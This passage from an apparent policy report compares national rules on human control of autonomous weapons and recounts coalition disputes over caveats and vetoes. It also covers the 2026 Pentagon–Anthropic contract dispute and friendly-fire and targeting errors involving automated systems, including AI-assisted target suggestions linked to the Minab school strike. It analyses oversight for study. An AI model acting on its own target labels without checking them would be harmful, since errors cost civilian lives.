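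Some other changes in 2026 affect how quickly weapons reach troops but not the rules for firing them. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memo of 28 September on defences against drones. Officials who reject a request must sign an explanation, commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the system, and the services must use each other's existing clearances. The Pentagon said the memo does not modify the rules on operational use. It could still affect coalitions, because more American systems may join the network sooner, leaving partners less time to learn their settings.

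Hegseth is also creating an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) gives October 2027 as the target for the command's initial capability. The project's leaders want legislation, but they expect the defense secretary to delegate existing authorities if Congress does not pass it. The headquarters could give allies one office to ask about American autonomous systems, though Vincent does not mention such a role.

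### Britain, France and Germany

*Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), the policy of Britain's Ministry of Defence, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. People can provide this by supervising the weapon in real time or by setting its operating limits beforehand. The ministry gave the example of a ship whose defences might have to fire on hypersonic missiles faster than a human could react.

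State B's pre-approved area and 0.90 threshold are operating limits of this kind. A British commander could plausibly run a launcher as State B does and still comply with the policy.

British ministers have also told Parliament that the country has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop any. The scope of this commitment is unclear because in 2024 the government declined a House of Lords committee's request to adopt an official definition of an autonomous weapon system. Without one, "fully autonomous" could mean any weapon that picks its own targets, or only one that operates with no human-set limits. Few commanders would want the second kind, so on that reading Britain gives up little by promising not to develop it.

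The ministry turned its principles into procedures in 2024 with JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI. It requires defence organisations to appoint senior officers responsible for AI and to assess ethical risks throughout a system's life. JSP 936 applies to AI across defence, including decision support systems, whereas the American directive covers only weapon systems. A review of British policy on autonomous weapons reportedly began in February 2026. It could change whether limits set in advance still count as human involvement when nobody is monitoring the weapon, which would matter more to allies than any other change.

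France distinguishes between fully and partially autonomous lethal weapon systems. Its Defence Ethics Committee, which advises the armed forces minister, explained the difference in an April 2021 opinion. A fully autonomous system can change its own operating rules, including its rules for engaging targets, beyond the framework that people gave it, and can act without the command assessing the situation. France rejects such weapons. A partially autonomous system can identify, classify and engage targets, but only within limits that the command has set. France may develop and use these systems.

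The names are misleading to anyone who knows the American definition. An American official would call B's launcher an autonomous weapon system because it selects and engages a target after activation. A French official could call it partially autonomous because people set the area and threshold, which the launcher cannot change. The two governments could disagree about whether the weapon is "fully autonomous" but still agree that an ally may use it.

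Germany's best-known statement on autonomous weapons is in the coalition agreement that the Social Democrats, Greens and Free Democrats signed in 2021. They rejected lethal autonomous weapon systems that are completely removed from human control and promised to work for an international ban. The agreement was a bargain between parties and did not instruct the armed forces. It lapsed when the coalition ended, so it does not bind the government of Christian Democrats and Social Democrats that took office in May 2025.

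The present government inherited a more durable diplomatic position, which Germany, France and five other European states set out in a 2022 paper for the UN weapons talks. They proposed to outlaw weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and to regulate the rest. This is close to the French distinction and likewise allows a wide range of weapons that fire by themselves within human limits. It does not specify how much autonomy a German officer may give a particular battery.

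### Japan and Australia

In June 2025, Japan's Ministry of Defense published AI guidelines for the research and development of defence equipment, an earlier stage than most of the rules above cover. Officials sort projects by risk, then put the high-risk ones through a legal and policy review and a technical review. The ministry will not develop a lethal weapon that operates without human involvement. Because the guidelines cover what engineers may build, they offer little help to an officer deciding whether to accept an ally's autonomous launcher on a shared network.

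Australia's 2019 paper for the UN talks, *Australia's System of Control and Applications for Autonomous Weapon Systems*, treats control as something many people exercise over a weapon's life, through design, testing, training, operating limits, command orders and evaluation after use, so no single step has to provide all of it. This is a realistic account of how armed forces manage any complicated weapon, but it makes responsibility hard to trace. If a dozen people each exercised some control over B's launcher, an inquiry may find that they all did an adequate job.

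The table compares the public positions. "Not specified" means only that the policy texts discussed here do not address the point; classified orders may do so.

| State | Who approves development and fielding | Human role at engagement | Who can override | What the policy excludes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Senior officials review some systems before development and again before fielding; exemptions and waivers apply | "Appropriate" judgement, with no general duty to approve each shot | The operator, for supervised systems | No type of autonomous weapon; cyber weapons fall outside the directive |
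| Britain | Normal defence approvals, with risk assessments and senior officers responsible for AI | Real-time supervision or limits set in advance | Depends on the system | Weapons without context-appropriate human involvement |
| France | The defence ministry, with advice from its ethics committee | Command sets the limits within which a system may act | The command | Fully autonomous lethal systems, as France defines them |
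| Germany | Not specified in the 2021 agreement | Some human control, undefined | Not specified | Lethal systems completely outside human control |
| Japan | Defence ministry reviews high-risk projects during research and development | Human involvement, undefined for individual shots | Not specified | Development of lethal systems without human involvement |
| Australia | Officials responsible for successive stages, from design to entry into service | Control spread over the weapon's life | Commanders, within their orders | No general ban in the 2019 paper |

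### Three phrases for human control

"Meaningful human control", "appropriate levels of human judgment" and "context-appropriate human involvement" can permit different acts, partly because control, judgment and involvement are different activities. Diplomats often treat the three phrases as meaning the same thing.

The campaign group Article 36 popularised the term "meaningful human control" in 2013. Heather Roff and Richard Moyes later spelled out what it might require: predictable and reliable technology, accurate information for the user about the target and its surroundings, a real opportunity for timely human judgement and intervention, and someone who is accountable for the result. Signing an order does not give users this kind of control over the outcome unless they can roughly foresee what the weapon will hit and can do something about it.

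A person can complete a judgement before the weapon acts. An officer might study the airspace, decide that only missiles are likely to approach along a certain path, and activate the launcher for the night. The officer has judged the use of force, perhaps with great care, even if everybody is asleep when the launcher fires. Involvement is an even looser standard, since it includes setting a limit or testing the software.

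The choice of adjective also matters. "Meaningful" suggests a minimum that applies everywhere, though people disagree about where it lies. "Appropriate" and "context-appropriate" let the requirement vary with the circumstances, and in a fast engagement there could be no requirement at all at the moment of firing. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic objects that neither version of the American directive makes clear what an appropriate level is. American diplomats defended the flexibility in 2018, arguing that no single level of human judgement suits every weapon and setting. They have a point, because a rule strict enough for a drone hunting soldiers in a town would leave a ship defenceless against a missile. But this flexibility gives most of the power to whoever decides what is appropriate, and each ally may assume that person is its own officer.

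In the three-state case, B could say that its officers had exercised appropriate judgement when they chose the area and the threshold, and that their involvement suited a context in which A's procedure was too slow. A supporter of meaningful human control would ask whether those officers knew how the classifier handled neutral aircraft, and whether anyone could have stopped the shot. If the officers didn't know and nobody could have stopped it, the shot would fail that test.

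If the object had been ten minutes away, speed would no longer be a reason to go without live supervision. An ally could then reasonably demand that supervision under British policy, because the context allows it. The American standard of "appropriate" judgement might require it too, but an American commander could still argue that the earlier decision was sufficient. The phrases lead to different results mainly when a person has time to act and the armed force would prefer not to wait.

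Terminology is a problem even within one government. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues that the American definitions need an update as the Pentagon puts AI into more weapons, because people disagree on what "autonomous weapons" means. Allies who negotiate in these terms should probably describe the machine's behaviour instead: what it may fire at, where, for how long, at what confidence level, and who can stop it.

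### Which differences would change a shot

Judging by the published texts alone, American, British, French and Australian policy would probably permit B's shot, provided that the launcher had passed the necessary reviews. The shot also seems to fall outside what Germany rejects, because people set the launcher's limits and could switch it off. Japan's guidelines do not address the question. The differences in wording between these policies therefore have little effect on this example, but some would matter if the facts changed slightly.

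- **Nobody is watching the launcher.** Under the American directive, it loses the exemption for supervised local defence and needs a senior review or a waiver. British policy could accept the preset limits as enough. This difference may decide whether the launcher is in the field at all, but once officials have approved it, it fires in both cases.
- **The software changes its own threshold.** Suppose B's officers had set the threshold at 0.95 and the software had lowered it to 0.90 after a week of heavy attacks. The object scored 0.94, so it would have survived under the officers' setting and dies under the machine's. France would have strong grounds to call this system fully autonomous and reject it. The American directive calls for fresh testing when learning changes how a system operates, but contains no comparable ban.
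- **The targets are people.** The American exemption for local defence covers equipment only. A similar system that selected individual soldiers would need the full review. This matters less in air defence than along a front line where armed drones patrol.
- **Software recommends the target and an officer approves it.** Directive 3000.09 does not treat the recommending software as an autonomous weapon. JSP 936 applies to it. An American and a British staff could use the same tool with different paperwork behind it, though nothing in this difference guarantees that the British officer would refuse a bad recommendation.

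None of these national policies has a general rule like State A's, which requires a human to approve every engagement. The closest public equivalent is the Pentagon's assurance about a human in the loop, which covers only "critical operational decisions". A real ally with a rule like A's would more likely impose it through a national caveat or an operation's rules of engagement, where outsiders cannot read it.

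### Limits set by suppliers

Companies that supply military AI can also use their contracts to set ethical limits on its use that go beyond the law. In 2026, a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, tested how effective such limits are.

In January, Hegseth told the Pentagon to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and on mass surveillance within the United States. The Pentagon responded in February and March with what the Arms Control Association calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company, including designating it a risk to the military supply chain.

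Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the company's reasons in a statement on 26 February. He accepted that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defence. But he objected that today's most advanced models are not reliable enough to run them and that proper safeguards do not yet exist. On surveillance, he argued that AI can assemble scattered, individually harmless data into a detailed picture of anyone's life, and that the law has not caught up. He added that the two restrictions had not, as far as Anthropic knew, held back the armed forces' use of its models.

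Pentagon officials said they had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which they called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. They objected to a supplier setting terms for operational decisions and wanted to use the model for all lawful purposes. President Trump's June memorandum later made this position general policy. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, subject to waivers of up to a year. The stated purpose is to protect troops and make sure their tools work "when they matter most".

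The two sides were arguing more about who should decide than about any particular strike. Each had a serious point. A supplier may know better than its customer where a model fails, and a legal use can still be reckless. But a commander cannot plan an operation around software that a company might withdraw halfway through, and voters cannot remove a company's executives. If Anthropic could have blocked a shot, it would also have added another party to the decision, one outside the chain of command.

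By 1 October, a headline beside C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) reported that a US appeals court had upheld the blacklisting. A government customer can evidently penalize a supplier heavily for its restrictions. Suppliers can also write limits that follow the government's own. OpenAI, which reached an agreement with the Pentagon at the height of the dispute, published contract language that bars its system from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The directive does not require a human to approve each target, so this clause forbids less than it may appear to. If the Pentagon loosens the directive, the contract's limit may loosen too.

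Even Anthropic's stricter term would leave much of the alliance problem unsolved. Claude is a general language model, better suited to sorting intelligence and drafting target lists than to classifying a missile in 25 seconds. The restriction on fully autonomous weapons does not apply if an officer approves each target on a list that Claude helped produce, even if that approval is only nominal.

A supplier's limit changes an engagement only if something enforces it in time. If the model refuses a task, or the company can cut off access, the strike may not happen. If the limit exists only in a contract, the company can seek a remedy only afterwards, and the ally whose aircraft or citizens were harmed is not a party to that contract. Two allies could also buy the same model on different terms, and their officers might then assume that the same software came with the same permissions.

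Trump's memorandum bans outside control by companies and adversaries. The ban does not mention allied governments, so its wording would not rule out an agreement that let an ally stop a shared system, but it does not give any ally that power either.

### What the public texts leave out

Armed forces classify the rules that matter most during an engagement, including rules of engagement, confidence thresholds, the areas where automatic fire is allowed, and the time an operator has to object. Comparing published policies can therefore misjudge which allies are most compatible. Two allies with nearly identical public policies could use confidence thresholds of 0.90 and 0.99, while two whose public language differs widely could have privately agreed on every setting.

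The United States publishes more than most of its allies, but large gaps remain. According to DefenseScoop (2026), the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies Directive 3000.09 and to which weapons. The latest targeting doctrine is not public, and the June memorandum provides for a classified annex. Outsiders can confirm that a senior review exists, but not whether a particular launcher went through it, qualified for an exemption or received a waiver.

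In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, a watchdog that reports to Congress, published a rare survey of practice, covering officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including systems that identify targets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four officials said their project's requirements did not align with the department's responsible AI tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. The Pentagon office that helps teach these tenets had filled three of its ten authorised posts.

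Ten projects are too few to represent the whole department, and some were at an early stage. The tenets also come from a 2021 memo that has less force than a formal instruction, so a project could depart from them without breaking Directive 3000.09. Still, if three of the ten officials closest to these systems did not know whether anyone would monitor them, an allied officer who has read only the published policy has little reason to assume that someone will.

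## How coalitions have handled divergent national limits

Allies had to reconcile conflicting national rules long before military AI became an issue. NATO did so during its 1999 air war over Kosovo and for years in Afghanistan, where people made every decision. In 2026 several European governments refused to let the United States use their bases or airspace for its war with Iran. American forces used AI to help choose targets in that war, but the refusals, like the older disputes, were about whether using force was lawful or wise, not about AI.

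### Kosovo: targets approved in capitals

NATO began bombing Yugoslavia on 24 March 1999 to stop the violence against Kosovo's Albanians. Its 19 member governments expected a campaign of a few days and approved only about 50 targets beforehand. The bombing lasted 78 days, and commanders had to keep asking for more targets. The Government Accountability Office's *Kosovo Air Operations* (2001) found that governments wanted to examine fixed targets one by one because they feared that civilian deaths would turn the public against the war and split the alliance. These examinations often added two weeks. Of the 778 fixed targets that the commanding general approved, 495 also needed approval from above him, and more than 150 targets were still awaiting a decision when the war ended.

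In *Operation Allied Force from the Perspective of the NATO Air Commander*, Michael Short, the American general who ran the air campaign, recalls sending out an order each day with the next day's targets and then waiting while each nation consulted its capital. If a government refused early enough, he gave the target to an ally with a less restrictive view of the law, but if the refusal arrived after the aircraft had taken off, he cancelled the strike.

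France claimed a broader power, which by Short's account let it veto an attack by any ally, not only by its own pilots. He says it vetoed attacks on a bridge he calls the "Rock-and-roll Bridge". Britain controlled which targets American aircraft flying from its soil could attack. Short recalls that Parliament approved these targets, which is hard to believe because the list changed daily, and elsewhere he says the decisions were made in Downing Street.

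Short resented the arrangement. The United States supplied about 70% of the aircraft, yet a country contributing less than a tenth of the effort could rule out a target. Some senior American officials told GAO that these constraints made the war two or three times as long. Both accounts come from American military witnesses, and an allied minister might reply that without the vetoes the alliance would not have held together long enough to win. GAO itself suggests that departing from American doctrine in this way may have kept the members united.

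This review did not prevent the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which NATO had mistaken for a Serbian logistics headquarters. Short blames bad intelligence and says the aircrews hit what he had told them to hit. He also says military lawyers had reviewed every target of the campaign at some level. The power to veto targets did not help because the reviewers thought the embassy was a headquarters. This mistake resembles the three-state case more closely than any of the vetoes do, because a wrong label led to an attack on a country outside the war. More time for review would have helped only if someone had used it to check the label.

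### General Jackson's refusal

On 12 June 1999, just after the bombing ended, a Russian unit from the international force in Bosnia moved to take over Pristina's airport. General Wesley Clark, NATO's American supreme commander in Europe, feared that Russia would claim its own sector of Kosovo. He ordered the leading British troops to block the runways to stop Moscow flying in reinforcements. General Sir Mike Jackson, the British commander of the NATO force entering Kosovo, refused. "I'm not going to start the Third World War for you," he told Clark, according to *NATO at War* (2014), a chapter by the political scientists David Auerswald and Stephen Saideman.

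Clark appealed without success to Jackson's British superior, General Sir Charles Guthrie, the chief of the armed forces. He later wrote that Jackson "remained under his national command authority, even though he was serving under me". NATO's doctrine makes the same distinction by leaving full command with the home government, and that distinction determined the outcome at Pristina.

Others besides Jackson refused. The Spectator (1999) reported that the French and the Americans played their red cards before the British did. Clark also asked for helicopters from Admiral James Ellis, an American who headed NATO's southern command, and Ellis referred the request to Washington. The Irish Times' *'Clash of the generals' hints at US, British tensions*, relaying a Newsweek story, reports instead that Ellis refused outright because Jackson would not support the operation. The top American officer,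 General Hugh Shelton, conferred with Guthrie and did not back Clark, so Washington also declined to support NATO's commander, even though he was an American general.

The argument ended quickly. The Independent, citing the same Newsweek story, reported that both generals sought political support in the hours after the order and only Jackson received it. A British brigadier who was at the airfield later described a "weird" 24 hours there to Prishtina Insight. The public learned of the refusal only months later, but the people involved always knew who had given the order and who had refused it.

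### Afghanistan: limits set beforehand

Jackson was reacting to an order that nobody had foreseen, but in Afghanistan governments tried to anticipate the orders their troops might receive and ruled some out through restrictions called caveats. The troops served in the NATO-led International Security Assistance Force (ISAF), a coalition that supported the new Afghan government. Saideman and Auerswald, in *Comparing Caveats*, cite NATO generals who put the number of known caveats at between 50 and 80. The most obvious restricted where troops could go. Others kept a contingent from taking the offensive, operating at night or in snow, or working with certain allies.

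Governments normally declared their official caveats to NATO and to the other contingents, so planners could try to work around them. They were less open about unofficial caveats, which a commander might discover only when asking for something. Some units also held back on their own initiative because they feared a political row at home. More than one senior commander called the unstated caveats "insidious".

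In the spring of 2006, rioters in the north-western city of Meymana attacked a Norwegian team, which called for help. ISAF could not send the troops nearby, mainly Germans, because caveats confined them to their own areas. British soldiers eventually relieved the Norwegians, and a senior American general told researchers that "it was a near thing". German officials later said that NATO had never asked their troops to come to an ally's aid and that their defence minister could have agreed, but allied officials disputed this. If the Germans were right, commanders may have stopped asking because they expected a refusal, and the caveat would then have restricted the coalition more than its wording required.

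Even when national governments gave permission, it could come late. Brigadier General Jocelyn Lacroix, a Canadian who led the NATO effort in Kabul in early 2004, needed Ottawa's approval before committing Canadian troops to riskier operations. Approval sometimes took 24 hours or more, and a few times he had to find an alternative to Canadian soldiers. In 2008, after a mass prison break, a French team of advisers and the Afghan battalion it was mentoring arrived about a day late for an important operation because the team needed permission from Paris.

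Saideman and Auerswald explain most of the variation by how each country governs itself. In a coalition government, the parties least keen on a mission demand conditions before they agree to it, and these become caveats. A president, or a prime minister whose party governs alone, has less need to bargain, so the leader's own views matter more. The evidence fits fairly well. Of the eight countries with large contingents that they class as coalition governments, only Denmark had loose caveats. Among the other eight, Britain, Poland and the United States had loose caveats throughout, while Romania and Spain had tight ones. The classification is debatable, since it lists Turkey as a coalition government although a single party had run it since 2002. Carleton University's *NATO in Afghanistan*, a summary of the two scholars' later book, reports the same general finding from more than 250 interviews.

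Canada's rules on the use of its troops changed with the officer in charge. General Ray Henault, who led the Canadian forces from 2001 to 2005, remembered the 1993 scandal in which Canadian soldiers in Somalia beat a detainee to death, and he kept tight control. His successor, Rick Hillier, had commanded ISAF under those rules and had to ask a Canadian colonel for the use of Canadian troops, often without success. He loosened the rules soon after taking over. "Everything I did over there was notification, not approval," said Brigadier General David Fraser, who commanded Canadian forces in Afghanistan in 2006.

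An ally that had learned Canada's limits in 2004 would therefore have been wrong about them in 2006. Germany changed its limits even more quietly. Its defence minister lifted some restrictions on offensive operations in April 2009, and members of the parliamentary defence committee were surprised to learn of the change in July.

A declared caveat also worked only if somebody checked that troops obeyed it. Colonel Roger Housen, who led the Belgian contingent in 2003–04, had to collect heavy weapons in the dangerous Panjshir Valley, but his government allowed its troops to operate only at Kabul airport and ISAF headquarters. He asked for an exception, and when the defence minister refused, he took Belgian soldiers to the valley anyway. *NATO at War* explains that the government could not monitor him and would not have found out unless someone died.

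### Bases and airspace in the Iran war

The 2026 dispute was about the use of territory rather than troops. According to an April Financial Times report in The Irish Times, Spain had banned the use of two jointly operated bases, Rota and Morón, for operations linked to the war and had closed its airspace to aircraft involved in attacks on Iran. Italy had refused to let American military aircraft involved in the conflict refuel at Sigonella, in Sicily, and France was considering overflight requests case by case.

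British Prime Minister Keir Starmer first refused to let the United States launch strikes from British bases, saying that he wanted to avoid the "mistakes of Iraq" and did not believe in "regime change from the skies". Within 24 hours he allowed the use of bases such as Diego Garcia, in the Indian Ocean, for "limited defensive purposes". This limit was open to dispute, because bombing an Iranian missile launcher could be defence or attack. Governments also have a legal reason to ask what a flight is for, since a state that knowingly assists an unlawful attack may share responsibility for it.

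President Trump said Britain should have acted faster and complained that NATO had not been there "when we needed them". At a White House meeting in April with Mark Rutte, NATO's secretary general, he was furious with France and Spain in particular. He had threatened to punish governments that did not support the war, but named no measures at the meeting. Rutte conceded that some allies had been "a bit slow", then said they were now doing everything Washington asked, which seemed inconsistent with Spain's ban.

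*Hegseth blasts Nato for not giving US access to European bases* (South China Morning Post, 2026), an Associated Press story, reports that in June Hegseth called the refusals "shameful", said they had put American troops at risk, and announced a six-month review of American forces in Europe. He tied the review's outcome to how quickly Europeans take over their own defence, and did not mention base access as a criterion. Washington had not given up on the Spanish bases either. *U.S. Expanding B-52 Bomber Capacity At Moron Air Base In Spain* (Altman and Trevithick, 2026) reports that by late August it was expanding its capacity for B-52 bombers at Morón.

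Some allies thought the refusals were a mistake. European governments had been telling Trump that bases in Europe let the United States project power around the world, and several NATO diplomats told the Financial Times that closing the bases had undermined this argument. One called it "a complete own goal". Governments in Poland and the Baltic states were annoyed too, and Chancellor Friedrich Merz said Germany had no plans to restrict the American bases there. In Snyder's terms, Spain had reduced its risk of entrapment, and its neighbours feared that this would raise the risk of abandonment for everyone.

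The diplomat who spoke of an own goal also questioned whether the hosts should have a say at all, arguing that these were American bases for American forces to use. Some of them are in fact jointly operated or under the host nation's control. Such questions are easier to settle before a war. GAO found in a separate report, also called *Kosovo Air Operations*, that in 1999 the United States had no detailed agreements with many of its allies about which airfields it could use, and the services had to arrange access as they went along.

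### When the decision takes seconds

In all these disputes, refusal worked because a known person or government had time to refuse. What happened while the allies were deciding also mattered.

| Decision | Who could refuse | Time taken | What happened meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombing a fixed target in Kosovo | Higher commanders, NATO's council and some capitals | Often two extra weeks | NATO did not bomb it |
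| Blocking Pristina's runways | Jackson, with London's support | Hours | The runways stayed open |
| Sending Canadians on a risky operation, 2004 | Ottawa | Sometimes 24 hours or more | The Canadians waited |
| Using British bases for strikes on Iran | The British government | Less than 24 hours | The bases stayed closed to strikes |
| Firing in the three-state case | Nobody designated in advance | 25 seconds | The system fires |

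In the human cases, a government could prevent an action by responding slowly. B's launcher fires unless somebody stops it, so a slow response lets it fire. If an officer telephoned State A's capital for instructions, the missile would launch before anyone there could answer. Waiting could also do harm in the older cases, as the Norwegians in Meymana discovered.

Better communications would not close the gap. Ottawa sometimes took 24 hours to answer Lacroix, and even a reply 100 times faster would have taken more than 14 minutes. The people at the other end usually cause the delay. In January 2002, American commanders in Bosnia waited a couple of days for Washington to decide whether they should pick up six terrorism suspects. According to *NATO at War*, one obstacle was that staff did not want to bother the defense secretary after seven in the evening.

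A refusal can be much quicker if the person entitled to refuse is operating the weapon. Pilots usually have this authority, and in 2011 British aircrews over Libya aborted bombing missions because there were civilians in the area. But an incident Short describes from Kosovo suggests that a few seconds may be too little time to identify a target. A pilot flying at 450 miles an hour, in bad weather and under fire, mistook tractors pulling wagons for military trucks and bombed them. Short had to watch the recording five times before he could see what they were. An operator with 25 seconds and a classifier's label might misidentify a target just as easily.

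Limits agreed in advance are a more promising precedent. Late in the Kosovo campaign, the commanding general was allowed to approve a fixed target himself if striking it was likely to cause fewer than 20 civilian casualties. Short wanted to go further by asking political leaders to approve whole categories of targets, such as power grids and command posts, and to list any individual targets they wanted spared. He would have decided everything else himself. Neither arrangement required waiting for a government's answer before each strike.

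State A could have used the same method by declaring a caveat, when it joined the network, that no launcher could fire automatically on a track from its radar. Software can apply such a rule instantly, and the neutral aircraft would have survived. But the rule would also have let a real missile through unless another ally's radar had detected it.

Older operations show the weaknesses of such limits. Software cannot apply a caveat that a government does not disclose, and Housen's trip to the Panjshir shows that a declared caveat does little if nobody monitors it. An enemy can also learn the limits. After NATO aircraft hit a bridge near Nis with about twenty civilians on or near it, Short's superiors told him to bomb bridges only between ten at night and three in the morning. He estimated that the Serbs would notice within about 48 hours and would then need to defend their bridges for only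 five hours a night.

Governments also cannot set limits for situations they have not imagined. *NATO at War* treats caveats as rules for situations a government expects, and red cards as a way to deal with unexpected ones. A launcher can apply any number of caveats, but it cannot judge that an order might start a war with Russia and refuse to carry it out, as Jackson did at Pristina.

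## Incidents involving automated and AI-assisted systems

In 2003 an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British jet after the battery's computer labelled it an enemy missile. In 2026 American missiles hit an Iranian school that a military database still listed as part of a naval base. Planners had used AI to help prepare their targets. People approved both attacks. Two days after the school strike, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American fighters. The evidence so far suggests that a pilot was responsible, though one commentator linked the incident to AI.

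### The British Tornado, 2003

On the night of 22–23 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado that was descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing the pilot and navigator. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises what the RAF's board of inquiry found.

The Patriot's computer classified radar tracks by their flight profile and other clues, including whether an aircraft answered an electronic challenge called identification friend or foe (IFF). One category was the anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The criteria for this category covered the many types available worldwide, not just those Iraq was likely to have, and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. The Tornado also did not answer the IFF challenge, so the symbol on the crew's screen showed a missile coming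 directly at them.

The challenge failed because of faults on both sides. The Tornado should have answered an encrypted signal, Mode 4, but its transponder was not working, most likely because of a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. Ground staff had checked the transponder before the engines started and found nothing wrong. All coalition aircraft in Iraq also used a simpler code, Mode 1, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes into the battery's equipment.

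The crew had about a minute to decide. They were fully trained, but to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, with little attention to false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. They fired in what they believed was self-defence, and they complied with their rules of engagement. State A's 40-second approval procedure would have fitted into that minute, but an approving officer looking at the same screen would have seen the same missile symbol.

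The board also listed "autonomous" operation of the battery as a contributory factor, meaning that the unit was working on its own, not that the weapon fired by itself. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, and the crew could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board thought that a wider view of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognise the Tornado as friendly. A better connection might have saved two lives in this case, although Lin-Greenberg warns that connecting allied systems can also spread mistakes.

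Authority over the airspace was divided as well. An American-led air operations centre in Saudi Arabia had tactical control of all air defence, while the land commander in Kuwait held operational command of the Patriots. The Tornado followed the published procedures for returning to base, but the staff who wrote them had not accounted for the Patriots' locations and range.

The RAF board and the US Army investigated in parallel and shared their evidence. The British investigators had the flight recorder, the wreckage and witness statements from both countries' forces. They identified eight contributory factors, five of which concerned the American battery and its rules. The other three concerned the Tornado's transponder, the routing of aircraft and misleading instructions to aircrew about flying without IFF.

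Both governments announced their conclusions on 14 May 2004, but emphasised different causes. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that US Central Command, which oversees American operations in the Middle East, attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's transponder. The American investigators found no negligence by the Patriot crew, and nobody faced charges or discipline. Caplin (2004), the British defence minister who informed Parliament, said no single cause was to blame. He mentioned the transponder, the Patriot's wide criteria, and rules of engagement that did too little to protect a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

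Britain did not quarrel publicly over this difference. The Ministry of Defence praised the US Army's "excellent co-operation and help" and began to carry out the board's twelve recommendations. The head of RAF Strike Command added others, including an IFF check with a control authority after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure. Britain could change its own aircraft and procedures but not the Patriot, so the board could only recommend sending its full report to the American investigators and having British liaison officers follow up on what they did.

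### What the Patriot review recommended

The Pentagon's advisers later supported much of the British criticism. In a summary of a classified report, the Defense Science Board (2005) found that the Patriot's operating protocol was "largely automatic" and that operators had learned to trust its software. That design suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq only nine ballistic missiles threatened the areas that Patriots were defending, all of which they engaged, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Even if the system had misclassified only one sortie in 10,000 as a missile, it would have produced about four false alarms, almost half the number of real missiles.

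On 2 April, eleven days after the first fatal error involving the Patriot system, two Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 returning to its aircraft carrier and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White (The Register, 2004). The Defense Science Board noted that the system had classified one of the aircraft in the two incidents as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile. In a third incident, an American pilot fired at a Patriot battery, believing it was an enemy one.

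The advisers were puzzled that nobody had fixed Mode 4, which had performed poorly in many training exercises. They recommended repairing it, setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft, sharing more data between air defences and giving operators more control over the Patriot's main actions. Greater operator control would have required changes to the software, displays and training. A person had made the final decision to fire at the Tornado, so another approval step would not have been enough unless the crew also had better information and practice in questioning the system.

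### The school at Minab, 2026

The United States and Israel began their war against Iran on 28 February 2026. That morning two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The building had once been inside a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces. An Amnesty International analysis of satellite images, cited by Military Times, found that a wall had separated the school from the compound between 2013 and 2016. The school also had its own website.

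The American target record still described the site as military. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, relaying a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that an intelligence analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool, but the tool was not connected to the official database the military uses to develop targets. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards without updating the database, which dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement was years behind schedule.

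Planners for the Iran war used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which draws on satellite images, drone video, radar and other intelligence. The New York Times (2026) reported that the Claude model used with Maven helps identify points of interest but does not create targets directly. The Decoder, citing earlier reports, describes a larger role for Claude, saying it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the Minab school site was among the places Maven recommended attacking that day.

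Even the last of these accounts describes Maven as part of a process that people ran. No published evidence shows that an AI chose the school on its own, or that software ordered the strike. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a human made the final decision, but he did not claim to know the results of the investigation.

Several groups of people had a chance to catch the error. The New Indian Express, summarising the Bloomberg report, lists intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers and commanders, and says that confidence in the military label stayed high throughout. If they all relied on the same record, they were not really independent checks, and may have offered much less protection than their number suggests. As an invented example, take five reviewers who each have a 50% chance of missing a mistake. All five would miss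 it only about 3% of the time if they worked from separate evidence, but the chance could stay close to 50% if they all depended on one wrong entry.

It is also unclear whether the school went through target vetting, an optional procedure in American doctrine that tests the intelligence behind a target. Nobody from Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm reviewed the site. The Pentagon had cut that team from ten people to one, according to officials who spoke to Bloomberg. The collapse of negotiations with Iran had also left planners only days to assess more than 1,000 possible targets. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, citing the same Bloomberg account, reports that with Maven's help, staff did in minutes some of the work on target lists that had taken hours in earlier wars.

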